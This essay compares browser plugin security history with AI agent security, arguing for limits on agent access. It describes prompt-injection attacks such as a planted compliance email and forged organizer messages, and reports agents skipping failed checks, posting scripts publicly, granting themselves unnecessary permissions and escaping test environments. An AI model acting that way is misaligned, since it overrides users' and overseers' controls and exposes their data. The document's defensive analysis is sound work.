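A package with a good record can still turn harmful, as happened that same month with postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send email. Its first 15 versions worked as described, but the next added one line that sent a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. An agent using it would have seen each email go out normally.

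### When the reviewed agent is not the one that acts

Even if a store reviewed the whole flight assistant, including its model, instructions and booking tool, the assistant on the Lisbon trip would still read an email, several fare pages and some hotel reviews that did not exist when the store tested it. Such text can affect what the assistant does next, so it works a little like the code that QuickLens downloaded.

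Manifest V3 requires an extension to include all its code in the package submitted to the store. The same rule would not work for an AI assistant, because an assistant that could read only text approved in advance could not look up the dates of a conference.

The comparison with remote code has limits. QuickLens ran whatever its server sent, whereas Claude models ignored nearly all the planted instructions in the Trajectory Labs tests. But nobody can yet read a model's weights to see how it handles hostile input, as a reviewer can with an extension's code. The store would have to test the assistant's resistance, and the result would apply only to the model tested.

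A provider can then replace that model without changing the assistant's own files, and the new model may react differently to the same hotel review. The assistant would keep its name, publisher and permissions in the store, but the most important part of what the reviewers tested would have been replaced.

### Pinning, re-approval and testing

Developers can prevent some changes by pinning a version, so the software accepts only the exact copy someone has approved. The software can compare the hash of each new copy with the hash of the approved one, as Authenticode did to detect altered files. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites a Singapore government standard that includes version pinning among its controls for ordinary software. Pinning would have kept postmark-mcp users on a version that did not copy their mail.

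Software pinned to one version also misses repairs. Cyberhaven used automatic updates to replace the malicious version of its extension with a safe one. Hsu and colleagues found that a third of Chrome extensions used code libraries with known flaws, and that half of a group of vulnerable extensions were still in the store, unrepaired, two years after researchers disclosed their flaws. A compromise is to delay routine updates by a few days and install urgent fixes at once. A two-day delay would have avoided Cyberhaven's malicious version, but not the ShadyPanda update, which stayed in use for more than a year.

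Users can't pin everything. A remote server's owner controls which version runs there. Model providers often let developers choose a dated version, but they eventually retire it. Even if every part of the flight assistant were pinned, it would still read new web pages.

Re-approval can only address visible changes. MCP lets a server notify the agent's software when the server's list of tools changes. The software could then compare the new descriptions with the approved ones and suspend any tool whose description differs. This would catch a clock tool whose description now mentions payments, but not a remote server that starts copying mail without changing its descriptions.

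Asking the user to approve every change would also produce more of the prompts that people stop reading. A store or an employer's IT department is better placed to check most changes, and could focus on the most important ones, such as a new owner or wider access. QuickLens had a new owner listed for 16 days before its malicious update. A review at the transfer might have found nothing, but the store could have held the new owner's first updates for closer inspection.

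Testing a program's behavior can reveal unannounced changes. A store could give the flight assistant a fake mailbox, a fake payment card and a travel site with malicious instructions in its reviews, then repeat the Lisbon booking whenever the provider changed the model. If no attack succeeded in 1,000 independent runs, the store could be 95% confident that the true success rate for those attacks was below about 0.3%. That figure would not apply to an attack with new wording, or to a tool that behaves well until it receives a command from a server to misbehave.

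The limits around the model are easier to test. A store could replace the flight assistant with attack scripts, as Meng and colleagues did to test ceLLMate, and check that none could spend more than 300 euros or cancel another trip. The result would still hold if the model were replaced, as long as the software that enforces the limits stayed the same.

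## How plugins were retired, and what could be retired in agents

A store can remove a harmful program, but the next program may have the same access. Browser makers eventually removed the interface that gave plugins their access.

Retiring an interface goes much further than withdrawing a permission. When a user disconnects the flight assistant from their mailbox, they revoke one grant and affect nobody else. Blocking a product affects everyone who uses it. *Adobe Plans to Kill the Flash Media Player* (Vanian, 2017) reports that Firefox blocked Flash in July 2015 because of security flaws that Adobe had not yet fixed. Users got Flash back once Adobe released a fix. Retiring an interface stops every program that depends on it, including those that never caused trouble, and prevents new ones from being written for it.

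### How Chrome removed NPAPI

Most plugins outside Internet Explorer used NPAPI, the Netscape Plugin API, which grew out of the 1995 specification. Google's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (September 2013) announced that Chrome would drop NPAPI in stages. Google blamed the API's old design for many of the browser's crashes and security incidents.

The Chrome Web Store stopped accepting new extensions that contained NPAPI plugins on the day of the announcement. Developers could still update existing ones. Google had planned to end those updates in May 2014, but moved the deadline to September so that developers could keep fixing security flaws.

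In January 2014 Chrome began blocking plugins on web pages by default, with temporary exceptions for five popular ones: Silverlight, Unity, Google Earth, Google Talk and Facebook Video. Java was about as popular as Unity, but InfoQ's *NPAPI Depricated* (2013) explains that it got no exception because Chrome already blocked it for security reasons. Developers of other plugins could not apply to join the list.

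The blocked plugins became click-to-play, and stayed inactive until the user chose to run them. A website could no longer start an installed plugin just by sending it data. In July 2014 Chrome made the option to run a plugin harder to find. Users saw a puzzle piece where the plugin should have been, and had to right-click it or use a small icon in the address bar. The Chromium Projects' *NPAPI deprecation* says this was meant to discourage developers from using NPAPI. The added difficulty could work even if users never thought about security, because a website that took extra clicks to use would lose visitors.

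In November 2014, Schuh (2014), in *The Final Countdown for NPAPI*, published the share of Chrome users who had launched each of the main plugins in a month:

| Plugin | September 2013 | May 2014 | October 2014 | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Earth | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Unity | 9.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 79% |
| Java | 8.9% | 7.2% | 3.7% | 58% |
| Facebook Video | 6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 50% |
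| Silverlight | 15% | 13.3% | 11% | 27% |
| Google Talk | 8.7% | 8.7% | 7% | 20% |

All the plugins except Java were exempt from blocking, so most of these declines must have had other causes. Use of the Google Earth plugin almost disappeared within eight months, probably because the new Google Maps could show the globe without a plugin. Silverlight and Google Talk declined least. Netflix used Silverlight for streaming, and browsers were still adding their own support for copy-protected video and video calls.

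Google went ahead with retiring NPAPI even though about one Chrome user in nine still used Silverlight. It ended the exceptions in January 2015 and turned NPAPI off in April, but left an override for advanced users and companies. It removed the override in September 2015, nine months after its original target.

### The end of Flash, Java applets and ActiveX

Chrome's built-in Flash player survived because it used Pepper instead of NPAPI. In July 2017 Adobe's *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content* announced that the company would stop updating and distributing Flash at the end of 2020. Adobe had planned this with Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. Chrome and Firefox removed Flash in January 2021, and on 12 January Adobe's own player began blocking Flash content.

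After three and a half years' notice, the South African Revenue Service still had tax forms that needed Flash. Later that month it released its own browser, which could run Flash but opened only the tax service's website. This restriction limited the danger of using a player that no longer received security fixes. The case also points to a weakness in monthly usage figures, which barely reflect a form that people open once a year.

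Java applets lost support gradually. Firefox dropped the Java plugin in March 2017, and Oracle, Java's owner, left it out of Java 11, released in September 2018. The programming interface for writing applets remained until Java 26, released in March 2026.

ActiveX has lasted longer. Microsoft left it out of its Edge browser in 2015 and disabled Internet Explorer on most Windows 10 computers in February 2023. But Edge has a special mode that runs ActiveX controls for companies' old internal sites, and Microsoft has promised to support that mode until at least 2029.

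### What made retirement possible

By 2013 browsers could do much of what people had needed plugins for, including playing video, drawing 3D graphics and using a webcam. For programs that needed deeper access to the computer, Google offered native messaging, which lets an extension exchange messages with a separately installed program. That program still has the user's full access, but a web page can't load it directly, as it could a plugin. Retiring NPAPI therefore moved some of this code out of the browser without getting rid of it.

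Phones had already pushed website owners to make the change. The iPhone never ran Flash, and Google noted that mobile devices did not support NPAPI. Anyone who wanted visitors on phones needed a version of their site that worked without plugins. Spiria's *Adobe Flash on death row* (2017) lists Apple's opposition, poor performance on phones, security flaws and better web standards among the causes of Flash's decline.

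Google knew from usage data which plugins people still needed, and a few browser makers had enough users to make a cut-off effective. *Google Chrome Continues Phase-Out of Old Netscape APIs* (Weiss, 2014) put Chrome's share of the browser market at 45.1% and Internet Explorer's at 19.9%. Mozilla was also restricting plugins, so developers could not keep most of their audience by recommending another browser.

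### What users and developers lost

Chrome removed NPAPI from its Linux version in 2014, more than a year before the other versions. In the discussion *Chrome for Linux planning to drop NPAPI support as soon as April*, one user complained of losing a game-streaming service and many games that needed Java. The user objected only to Google starting with the platform with the fewest users, not to ending NPAPI itself.

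A Hackaday writer misses the VLC media player's plugin, which could play any format VLC could, in any browser that supported NPAPI. Browser makers later built some of these abilities into the browser itself, which made it larger and more complex. Mozilla had deleted the NPAPI documentation, so the writer had to piece it together from web archives. A reader replied that administrators used to face a serious flaw in Flash or Java "like every other week". Both can be right, since a useful interface can still take too much work to defend.

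Retiring plugins also gave browser makers more control. A developer could once add an ability to the browser by writing a plugin, but now has to wait for the browser makers to provide it. Browser makers can also drop the alternatives they recommend. In 2013 Google recommended Native Client and Chrome apps as alternatives to NPAPI. In 2016 it announced the end of Chrome apps on Windows, Mac and Linux, and in 2017 it began replacing Native Client with WebAssembly, a standard that other browsers also supported. Developers who had followed Google's 2013 advice had to move their software again.

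### The short life of ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI has already retired one way of connecting outside services to a language model, the ChatGPT plugin. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* introduced it in March 2023, with early examples from Expedia, Slack and others. These plugins were closer to today's MCP tools than to Flash. Each ran on its maker's server and had a manifest with one description for the user and another for the model. Users chose which plugins to turn on in a conversation, up to three at a time.

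OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April. KnowTechie quotes the company's explanation that users and developers had adopted GPTs, customized versions of ChatGPT that anyone could make without writing code. Before plugins launched, testers had found that without safeguards they could send fraudulent email or carry out prompt injection, but there is little evidence that OpenAI closed them for security reasons.

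Demand for plugins also seems to have been weak. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said they lacked "product market fit", according to Gizmodo. In *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* (June 2023), Willison wrote that he used OpenAI's own browsing and coding tools every day but had found no outside plugin worth keeping. Rickard, in a piece with the same title, suggested that the model often picked the wrong plugin or failed to combine several calls reliably.

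Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* compares just over 1,000 plugins with over 3 million GPTs. The comparison exaggerates the difference in demand, because plugin developers needed an invitation and a server. OpenAI claimed that GPTs could do everything plugins could. One user objected that a GPT came with tools its creator had chosen. With plugins, he said, he could combine tools from different makers in one conversation, for example to read a PDF, search the web and draw a diagram. Another user replied that such combinations had been powerful but "unpredictable and uncontrollable", but did not claim this was why OpenAI ended plugins.

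GPTs could still call outside services, so OpenAI had retired one kind of package but kept most of its access. OpenAI is now also retiring GPTs. According to its *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, most Enterprise customers could no longer create them after 26 October 2026. The standard retirement date is 11 December, but some government and other customers have until February 2027. OpenAI calls the replacement a plugin, and it combines instructions, files and connected apps.

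OpenAI could shut down its first plugins on a fixed date because every request went through its own service. Agents that run on users' computers or use ordinary website logins are harder to cut off.

### Modes that skip all checks

The clearest candidate for retirement is the setting that lets a coding agent run commands without asking for permission. Claude Code's version has "dangerously" in its name, and Anthropic calls it unsafe in most situations. Yet in June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

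People used this mode partly because the alternatives were inconvenient. A sandbox needs new settings for each new ability, and manual approval produces constant prompts. Auto mode is now available as a replacement, and in August Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its main plans for the reviewer's extra work. Anthropic reports that the payroll software company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were driving its engineers to turn off the checks. This is a vendor's customer story, but it suggests that some people who skip checks would accept a reviewer.

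The dangerous mode still exists, but Anthropic's *Permission modes*, from November 2026, describes limits on it. A project's own settings can't turn it on, so downloading a stranger's code doesn't remove a user's checks that way. Rules that forbid particular actions still apply. Administrators can also disable the mode for everyone in their organization, according to Claude Code Playbook's *Permission Modes*. Chrome was in roughly the same position in early 2015, when it had turned NPAPI off but left an override.

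Removing the override completely would hurt some careful users. A developer may run the agent in a disposable virtual machine with no passwords or private files, where prompts protect very little. Agent makers could keep the override for such machines and remove it elsewhere, though the software would need a reliable way to recognize them. The June figure predates auto mode becoming the default. Before setting a removal date, Anthropic would need newer figures like those in Chrome's table, preferably with a count of how many sessions using the override ran in isolation.

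### Tokens and logins that last too long

An access token is data that a program sends to a service instead of a password. If a token covers a whole account and doesn't expire, anyone who steals it can keep using the account until somebody notices. The flight assistant needs access to the mailbox for perhaps an hour, but a connection set up for one trip may still work a year later.

Services can replace passwords with tokens that expire quickly and cover only certain actions, much like a single-use payment authorization for the Lisbon trip. Email provides a precedent for cutting off password access. In 2022, Google and Microsoft began blocking mail programs that signed in with only a username and password, and most developers switched to OAuth. Because the providers enforced the change, every mail program had to comply, regardless of who made it.

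OAuth tokens can still be broad and long-lived, so that change solved only part of the problem. Shorter lifetimes would interrupt people who want an agent to watch their mail for months. A provider could renew such an agent's access automatically if it only reads new messages, and ask the user again before letting it send or delete anything.

A website login poses a similar problem. Since August 2026, ChatGPT's agent for longer tasks has been able to work on some websites after the user signs in, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The model doesn't see the password, but the session may stay signed in for future tasks. Users can delete this session data for one site or for all of them. Ending the session after each task by default would be safer, but users would have to sign in again.

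### Clicking through a logged-in browser

An agent that clicks through a website can usually do anything the user could do there. If a travel site offered one tool for searching fares and another for booking a flight, the agent would not need access to the page for cancelling trips. OpenAI added support for such tools on 31 August through WebMCP, a standard that lets a web page offer functions directly to an agent.

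Agents still need to be able to click. OpenAI suggests using its agent to book an appointment at a US motor vehicle office or check medical costs in an insurer's portal, and many such sites may never build tools for agents. Google could retire NPAPI because browsers had replaced most of its uses for everyone at once, but each website has to build its own replacement for clicking.

A narrow tool also gives little protection if the agent can still click on everything else. An assistant following a planted instruction to cancel the user's other trips would just go to the cancellation page. The agent's maker would have to turn off clicking on sites that offer suitable tools, perhaps with an exception for when a tool fails. Chrome retired plugins in a similar order, adding the replacement first and removing the old method later.

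OpenAI's browser, Atlas, shows how a company can retire a product and still offer the same access through another. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that Atlas, which had leaked data in researchers' tests, would stop working on 9 August. The reason it gave was that it was moving the browser's agent features into ChatGPT and Codex. Sixteen days after Atlas closed, ChatGPT's agent gained the ability to work on signed-in websites.

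### Who could enforce a cut-off

Phones helped end plugins by not supporting them, which gave website owners a reason to replace Flash. Phones give website owners less reason to build narrow tools for agents. A phone app normally can't control other apps or read their data, but OpenAI gets around part of this restriction by giving the agent a browser on OpenAI's servers, which users can direct from a phone.

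The companies that sell the leading agents could act much as the browser makers did. They control the software, they can measure how people use it, and an agreement among a few of them would cover many users. But they compete on how much their agents can do without stopping to ask the user, so the first company to remove a popular mode might lose customers to the others. A shared removal date would reduce that risk, as it did when Adobe and the browser makers planned the end of Flash together.

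Models that anyone can download make such an agreement much easier to avoid. A programmer can connect one to a simple program that runs every command the model writes, and no company can switch that program off. Some browsers also escaped the plugin cut-off, and Hackaday notes that Pale Moon still runs plugins. But a plugin is of little use once websites stop supporting it, while an agent without checks can work on its owner's files even if nobody else uses one.

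Removing the mode from commercial products would still protect people who use it because they can turn it on with a single setting. Few of them would build their own agent to get it back. Removal would do much less to stop determined users, or attackers who want an agent without limits.

The services that hold the accounts can better enforce a cut-off. If a mail provider stops issuing tokens that never expire, neither a commercial agent nor a downloaded model can get one. Clicks are harder to control, because a website may not be able to tell an agent in the user's browser from the user. The travel site could require confirmation on the user's phone for every cancellation, but that would protect the user only if the agent could not also operate the phone.

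## The argument from browsers to agents, premise by premise

Mail providers, browser makers and agent companies could all cut back what agents can reach. Browser history gives them a reason to do so only if agents resemble plugins in the ways that matter. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Browsers became safer because their makers limited what outside code could reach, instead of trusting its publishers.
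2. Agents pose the same risk, because they have the user's access and process content from hostile strangers.
3. Agent makers can enforce the same limits without making agents useless.
4. Agent makers should therefore adopt these limits now.

If browsers became safer for other reasons, the limits may do little to make agents safer. If agents go wrong in ways that plugins did not, the limits may not prevent the harm. If the limits stop agents from doing useful work, people will turn the limits off.

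### Why browsers became safer

Chrome's developers credited automatic updates and warnings as well as limits on access. *Browser Security* (Reis, Barth and Pizano, 2009) lists three factors that determine users' risk: how much damage a flaw can do, how long people keep using a version with a known flaw, and how often they visit malicious sites. Chrome used a sandbox to reduce the damage, automatic updates to shorten the time, and warnings to reduce the visits. If each measure halved its factor, the total risk would fall to an eighth of its original level, but nobody could tell from the total alone how much each measure had contributed. Only the sandbox limited access, and in 2009 it did not yet cover plugins.

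The way a browser was updated made a large difference to how many people had the latest fixes. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, Duebendorfer and Frei (2009) used visits to Google's servers to measure the share of each browser's users who had the newest version three weeks after its release. Chrome, which updated itself silently, reached 97% at best. Firefox, which needed a click, reached 85%, Safari 53%, and Opera, which made people reinstall the browser, 24%.

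Outdated plugins were also a problem. Microsoft reported that Java exploits made up between 84.6% and 98.5% of its monthly detections related to exploit kits in 2013. These kits are ready-made sets of attacks that criminals put on web pages. Newer versions of Java may already have fixed the flaws, but many users did not know they had to upgrade.

Attacks on Java then fell sharply, but it is hard to separate the causes. According to Microsoft (2016), Java applets accounted for almost half of the malicious objects it detected on web pages in some quarters of 2014, and for almost none by the end of 2015. During those two years, Java began requiring signatures on applets, Internet Explorer began blocking outdated ActiveX controls, and several browsers were dropping Java. A signature requirement is a rule about publishers, so the decline is not clear evidence that limits work better than trust.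 Attackers also moved to Flash, which made up more than 93% of detections in every quarter of 2015. These figures are shares, so they don't show whether the total number of attacks fell.

Browser makers also wrote better code. The Chromium Projects' *Quarterly Updates* (2026) report that Chrome replaced its PNG decoder with one written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. During 2025, the share of Chromium's own C++ code protected by checks for a related type of error rose from 65% to 78%. By mid-2026, an AI agent was automatically finding and confirming flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. This work removes flaws without limiting any program's access. But the Chrome team is also building a much stronger sandbox with Microsoft, so it evidently doesn't expect better code to be enough.

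In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a fix was public. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of them, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. The researchers, who work for Google, take this as a sign that browser hardening works, though they add that attackers may have become better at hiding. Hardening includes both better code and stronger limits. The sandbox escapes discovered in 2025 favor limits as the explanation, because none used a general flaw in the browser sandbox itself and attackers had to go through parts of the operating system or the hardware.

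The first premise is therefore right only if it means that limits were one important cause among several. Updates can fix only known flaws, whereas a sandbox also reduces the damage from unknown ones. Neither updates nor better code protect against a malicious extension developer, and automatic updates delivered the harmful version of Cyberhaven's extension to its users.

The other causes also have counterparts for agents. Parker describes how Google generates malicious test sites, measures how many attacks on Chrome's agent succeed after each change, and sends out fixes through Chrome's automatic updates. An agent maker that copied only the limits would leave out much of what helped browsers.

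### Prompt injection and ordinary software flaws

The second premise is that a hostile web page poses the same danger to an agent as to a plugin. But a programmer can usually fix a plugin's flaw so that the same attack never works again. Reis and colleagues note that a security fix is often as simple as adding a missing check that data fits into the memory set aside for it.

Prompt injection superficially resembles SQL injection, an old attack on websites that use databases. If a site builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types as their name, a visitor can type part of a command instead, and the database will run it. Developers prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

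David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that nobody can repair a language model this way, because a model only predicts the next piece of text. Marking some of the text as data, or training the model to prefer the user's instructions, therefore makes attacks harder without ruling them out. In December 2025, OpenAI similarly wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

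Some attacks also contain nothing that looks like an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It read like a routine message about a company restructuring, listed a few tasks, and mentioned that the reader's assistant had authority to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In tests where the user had asked for research on the day's emails, the attack worked half the time. OpenAI compares such attacks to the tricks con artists play on people, and says filtering them is much the same problem as detecting a lie.

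For the Lisbon trip, someone might forge a message from the conference organizer saying that the event had moved to the following week. The assistant is supposed to act on dates in the organizer's messages, so it would book the wrong flight by doing what the user wanted. Programmers couldn't fix this by stopping the assistant from using what it reads, because it needs those dates to book the right flight.

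But attacks that exploit a program's normal behavior are much older than language models. IntraApp was working as its author intended when it started an attacker's program. Hardy insists that the compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. The code became dangerous only when the company gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory.

Browsers have been confused deputies too. A web page can make a visitor's browser send a command to the visitor's home router, which may accept it because it comes from inside the home network. In 2025, Chrome began requiring permission before a public website can contact devices on the local network, though the browser still sends other requests on a page's behalf.

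Agents can't be repaired as fully as these older deputies. Before adopting capabilities, Hardy's company let programs choose which of their two sources of permission to use. The compiler could then open the debugging file with the customer's permission alone, and the system would refuse if the customer had named the billing file. The repair was clumsy, but it worked because a programmer knew which line of code served the customer and which served the company. A language model can't reliably tell whether a step follows from the user's request or from a hotel review. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends limiting its actions through safeguards that don't depend on a model.

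Recent models resist injection much better, which makes the difference matter less in practice. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against a Claude model released in February 2026 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode's checks on, and that 3.7% succeeded without them.

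The February and July tests were different, so they don't measure the improvement exactly. Zero in 129 independent scenarios would also be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. Still, an attack may become rare enough for many uses, though it can never be ruled out. Training can't give a developer the assurance that a parameterized query gives, that the same trick will keep failing.

The second premise holds for the damage hostile content can do, but not for how developers can repair the weakness. This difference strengthens the case for limits, because browser makers could issue patches when a sandbox failed, while agent makers have only a model that resists hostile content most of the time.

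### Means that the agent chooses itself

A Flash player that could not open a file did not try to open it with another program, unless an attacker had taken over the player. An agent that can't complete a step will often try another way, which is a large part of what makes it useful. After two days of use, Willison described Claude Fable 5 as "relentlessly proactive", with many tricks for reaching its goal.

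Only some of the four causes of dangerous actions that Anthropic names have a close precedent in browsers:

| Cause | Example | Closest browser case |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | After a login error, an agent searches the user's files for another access key | None |
| Honest mistake | An agent changes a shared resource that it takes for a test copy | Two ActiveX controls that used the same file name by chance |
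| Prompt injection | An agent follows an instruction in a hotel review and cancels a booking | IntraApp starting a program chosen by an attacker's page |
| Misalignment | An agent pursues a goal of its own | A malicious extension, though a person chose its goal |

Anthropic's records contain several overeager actions. In one, an agent tried to release new software, failed an automatic check, and tried again with an option that skipped the check. In another, an agent tried to share a script for debugging by putting it on a public website. No outsider had planted an instruction in either case. Anthropic said in March 2026 that it was not seeing misalignment in practice, though it tests every model for it. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

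Chrome's extension designers assumed an honest developer and a hostile website. For an agent, limits also have to work when the user, the developer and every website are honest. A sandbox can work in that case because it blocks a command whatever the reason for it. A permission prompt works less well if the agent can answer it.

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested what agents do with such prompts on Android phones. It used 67 ordinary tasks in five apps, such as setting an alarm, and showed the agent a permission request at the third step. Some requests were necessary for the task, such as letting the clock app send notifications so the alarm could sound. Others were unnecessary, such as letting it use the microphone so the user could stop alarms by voice. Three independent experts checked this classification. The agent could read the whole request and could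 always refuse an unnecessary one.

The agents granted between 25.6% and 69.2% of the unnecessary permissions, depending on the model. The researchers then added instructions that took the model through four steps, ending with a refusal if the permission was not strictly necessary:

| Model | Unnecessary permissions granted | With the four steps | Necessary permissions granted | With the four steps |
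|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 56.1% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 52.9% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 26.8% | 0.5% | 74.2% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.6% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 16.2% |

The instructions nearly eliminated unnecessary grants, but they also made every agent except Qwen's refuse most of the permissions it needed. A gentler reminder to ask whether the task required the permission worked fairly well for Gemini, which then granted 22.7% of the unnecessary permissions and 94% of the necessary ones. The same reminder cut GPT-5's necessary grants almost in half.

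The agents' decisions also depended on things that should not have mattered. In one test, the calendar app asked for the user's contacts so it could share playlists, which makes no sense for a calendar. Agents granted this in 6 of 41 trials while working in a music app, and in 43 of 56 while working in the calendar. In another test during calendar tasks, changing only the requesting app's name, from the calendar to the music app, reduced grants from 26 of 32 to none.

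These results are consistent with an agent that clears obstacles to continue its task, but they can't prove that explanation. The researchers inserted artificial requests into one agent framework and used models that are no longer the newest. Even so, the tests expose a problem with using Android's permissions for agents. Android shows a prompt so that someone other than the app decides. If the agent presses "Allow", the program doing the work has approved its own access. The researchers suggest separating the work from the approval, but they did not test a system that does so.

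Such behavior also varies between versions of a model. Claude Mythos 5 ranked between two earlier models in Anthropic's tests of safety in coding and computer use, although it had the best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, but not as good as some other models. In the July figures without auto mode's checks, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5, about a quarter of the rate for Opus 5.

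A newer or more capable model therefore may not be safer in every respect. If a company lets its agent answer permission prompts because one version did so sensibly, it has to test the next version too.

### The right recipient and the wrong message

The third premise is that agents can still be useful when their permissions are limited. Several of the systems described earlier support this, including ceLLMate and Progent, which blocked attacks while agents kept completing tasks. But a permission also allows every harmful use of it, and this matters more when a program decides for itself how to do a task.

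Suppose the user asks the flight assistant to email the Lisbon itinerary to their manager. The user has given it permission to read mail about the trip and send one message to the manager. The assistant finds the booking confirmation in an email thread where the user had forwarded it to a friend. Earlier in that thread, the user mentions plans to interview for another job while in Lisbon. The assistant forwards the whole thread to the manager.

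Nobody attacked the assistant, and it stayed within its permissions. A sandbox would not stop the message, because sending mail is an ordinary request to a permitted website. A rule about recipients would not stop it either, because the manager is the right recipient. SOPGuard would not warn the user, because the text comes from the webmail site and goes back into the same site. Claude Code's reviewer doesn't receive tool results, so a similar reviewer might receive only a request to forward a numbered message to the manager, as the user had asked.

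A narrower tool could prevent this particular mistake. It would put the flight number, dates and times from the booking in a fixed message, with no way to attach anything else. But it also couldn't add that the user will miss Monday's meeting, and the user would need another tool for the next kind of email. Alternatively, the assistant could show the user every message before sending it, as Chrome's agent tries to do. That works for one itinerary, but someone whose assistant answers 40 emails a day would be back to reading 40 prompts.

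OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so its software limits how much each customer can receive. This is a good model for the ticket purchase but not for the message to the manager, because no rule can limit the damage from one email. ChatGPT has a separate check that detects when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and then shows the user the information or blocks the transfer. But this check is most useful when the recipient is unexpected, and here the user chose the recipient.

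A stricter limit would remove more of the risk but also make the agent less useful. David C cites a proposal, made in an online discussion, to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. After reading the organizer's message, the flight assistant could not spend the user's money, because the organizer is not allowed to. The Record notes that the proposal's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

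Extensions have the same weakness on a smaller scale, since one with permission to change a page can change it badly. But their code is mostly fixed, so a developer can find the mistake and correct it for everyone. The assistant decides each time which message to forward, and it could send the right one on a hundred trips before it sends the wrong one. The third premise is therefore strong for purchases, deletions and access to unrelated accounts, but weak when the harm depends on the meaning of what the agent writes.

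### Which premises people dispute

The University of Washington researchers who tested seven browsers accept that limits protected the web and that agents endanger that protection, but they doubt that today's products can have both the limits and the abilities. According to the university's account, there is currently no clear way to solve the problems they found while keeping what the browsers can do. Kohlbrenner judges that the agents are not ready for the public but adds that "they may get there in time". The researchers thus dispute the third premise as it applies to current products, which implies that users should wait.

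In the conference talk *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026) puts more of the blame on browser makers, saying they are "intentionally" dismantling decades of protections and calling the results "design choices, not vulnerabilities". The examples include an agent that can reach the user's files and another that can run scripts on any website. Bargury, whose company sells security for agents, reports taking over accounts on Slack and other services through up-to-date agentic browsers.

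None of this disputes the three premises. The talk even supports the third, because it credits fixed filters and human review with making some agents meaningfully harder to attack, although the speaker's team found ways around them too. Its claim that companies are dismantling protections is slightly overstated. The same-origin policy still stops one ordinary website from reading another, though the agent is a new way around it.

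Google accepts all three premises, with reservations about how much limits can do. Parker calls the planning model "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection and extends Chrome's boundaries between sites to the agent. Google also relies on its reviewer, user confirmations, and scans of every page for planted instructions. It started with simpler site lists because it could not predict how much the full design would inconvenience users. Data on ordinary use could settle this practical doubt about the third premise.

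Anthropic has a stronger objection to the third premise. It calls sandboxing safe but hard to maintain, and points out that anything needing the network breaks the isolation. It therefore relies on a reviewer model's judgment alongside fixed rules. It says the reviewer "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable", but the reviewer's known misses are a reason to keep some hard limits.

OpenAI's comparison with con artists is more relevant to the second premise. If injection is a kind of deception, a better model may resist it as a careful person would, and OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist it better than a human. For now, the company recommends giving an agent the same controls that a human employee would have in its position. For the ticket purchase, this recommendation leads to the same spending limit as the browser argument, although it is based on a comparison with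 people instead of plugins.

Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* disputes the third premise more broadly. Computer scientists already knew how to design a secure operating system when Microsoft released Windows 95. The essay argues that nobody knows how to do the same for AI, and that existing techniques either restrict what agents can do or make attacks harder without ruling them out. This is a fair objection to promises of a secure general-purpose assistant. It is a weaker objection to limits on particular actions, since a bank can enforce a spending limit without knowing how to make the model secure.

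The same essay gives a good reason for the word "now" in the conclusion. Programs for Windows 95 could do anything to any file, and developers came to rely on that. Microsoft could not remove that access without breaking thousands of programs, so it moved users to a different line of Windows, which took until Windows XP in the 2000s. David C gives a similar warning from SQL injection. People had described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protection.

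Agent makers could instead wait for models that resist manipulation well enough to make strict limits unnecessary. Progress between February and July 2026 makes that less far-fetched than it was a year ago. But better resistance would not have kept the job interview out of the manager's inbox, and the longer a company waits, the more customers it will have whose daily work depends on unlimited access.
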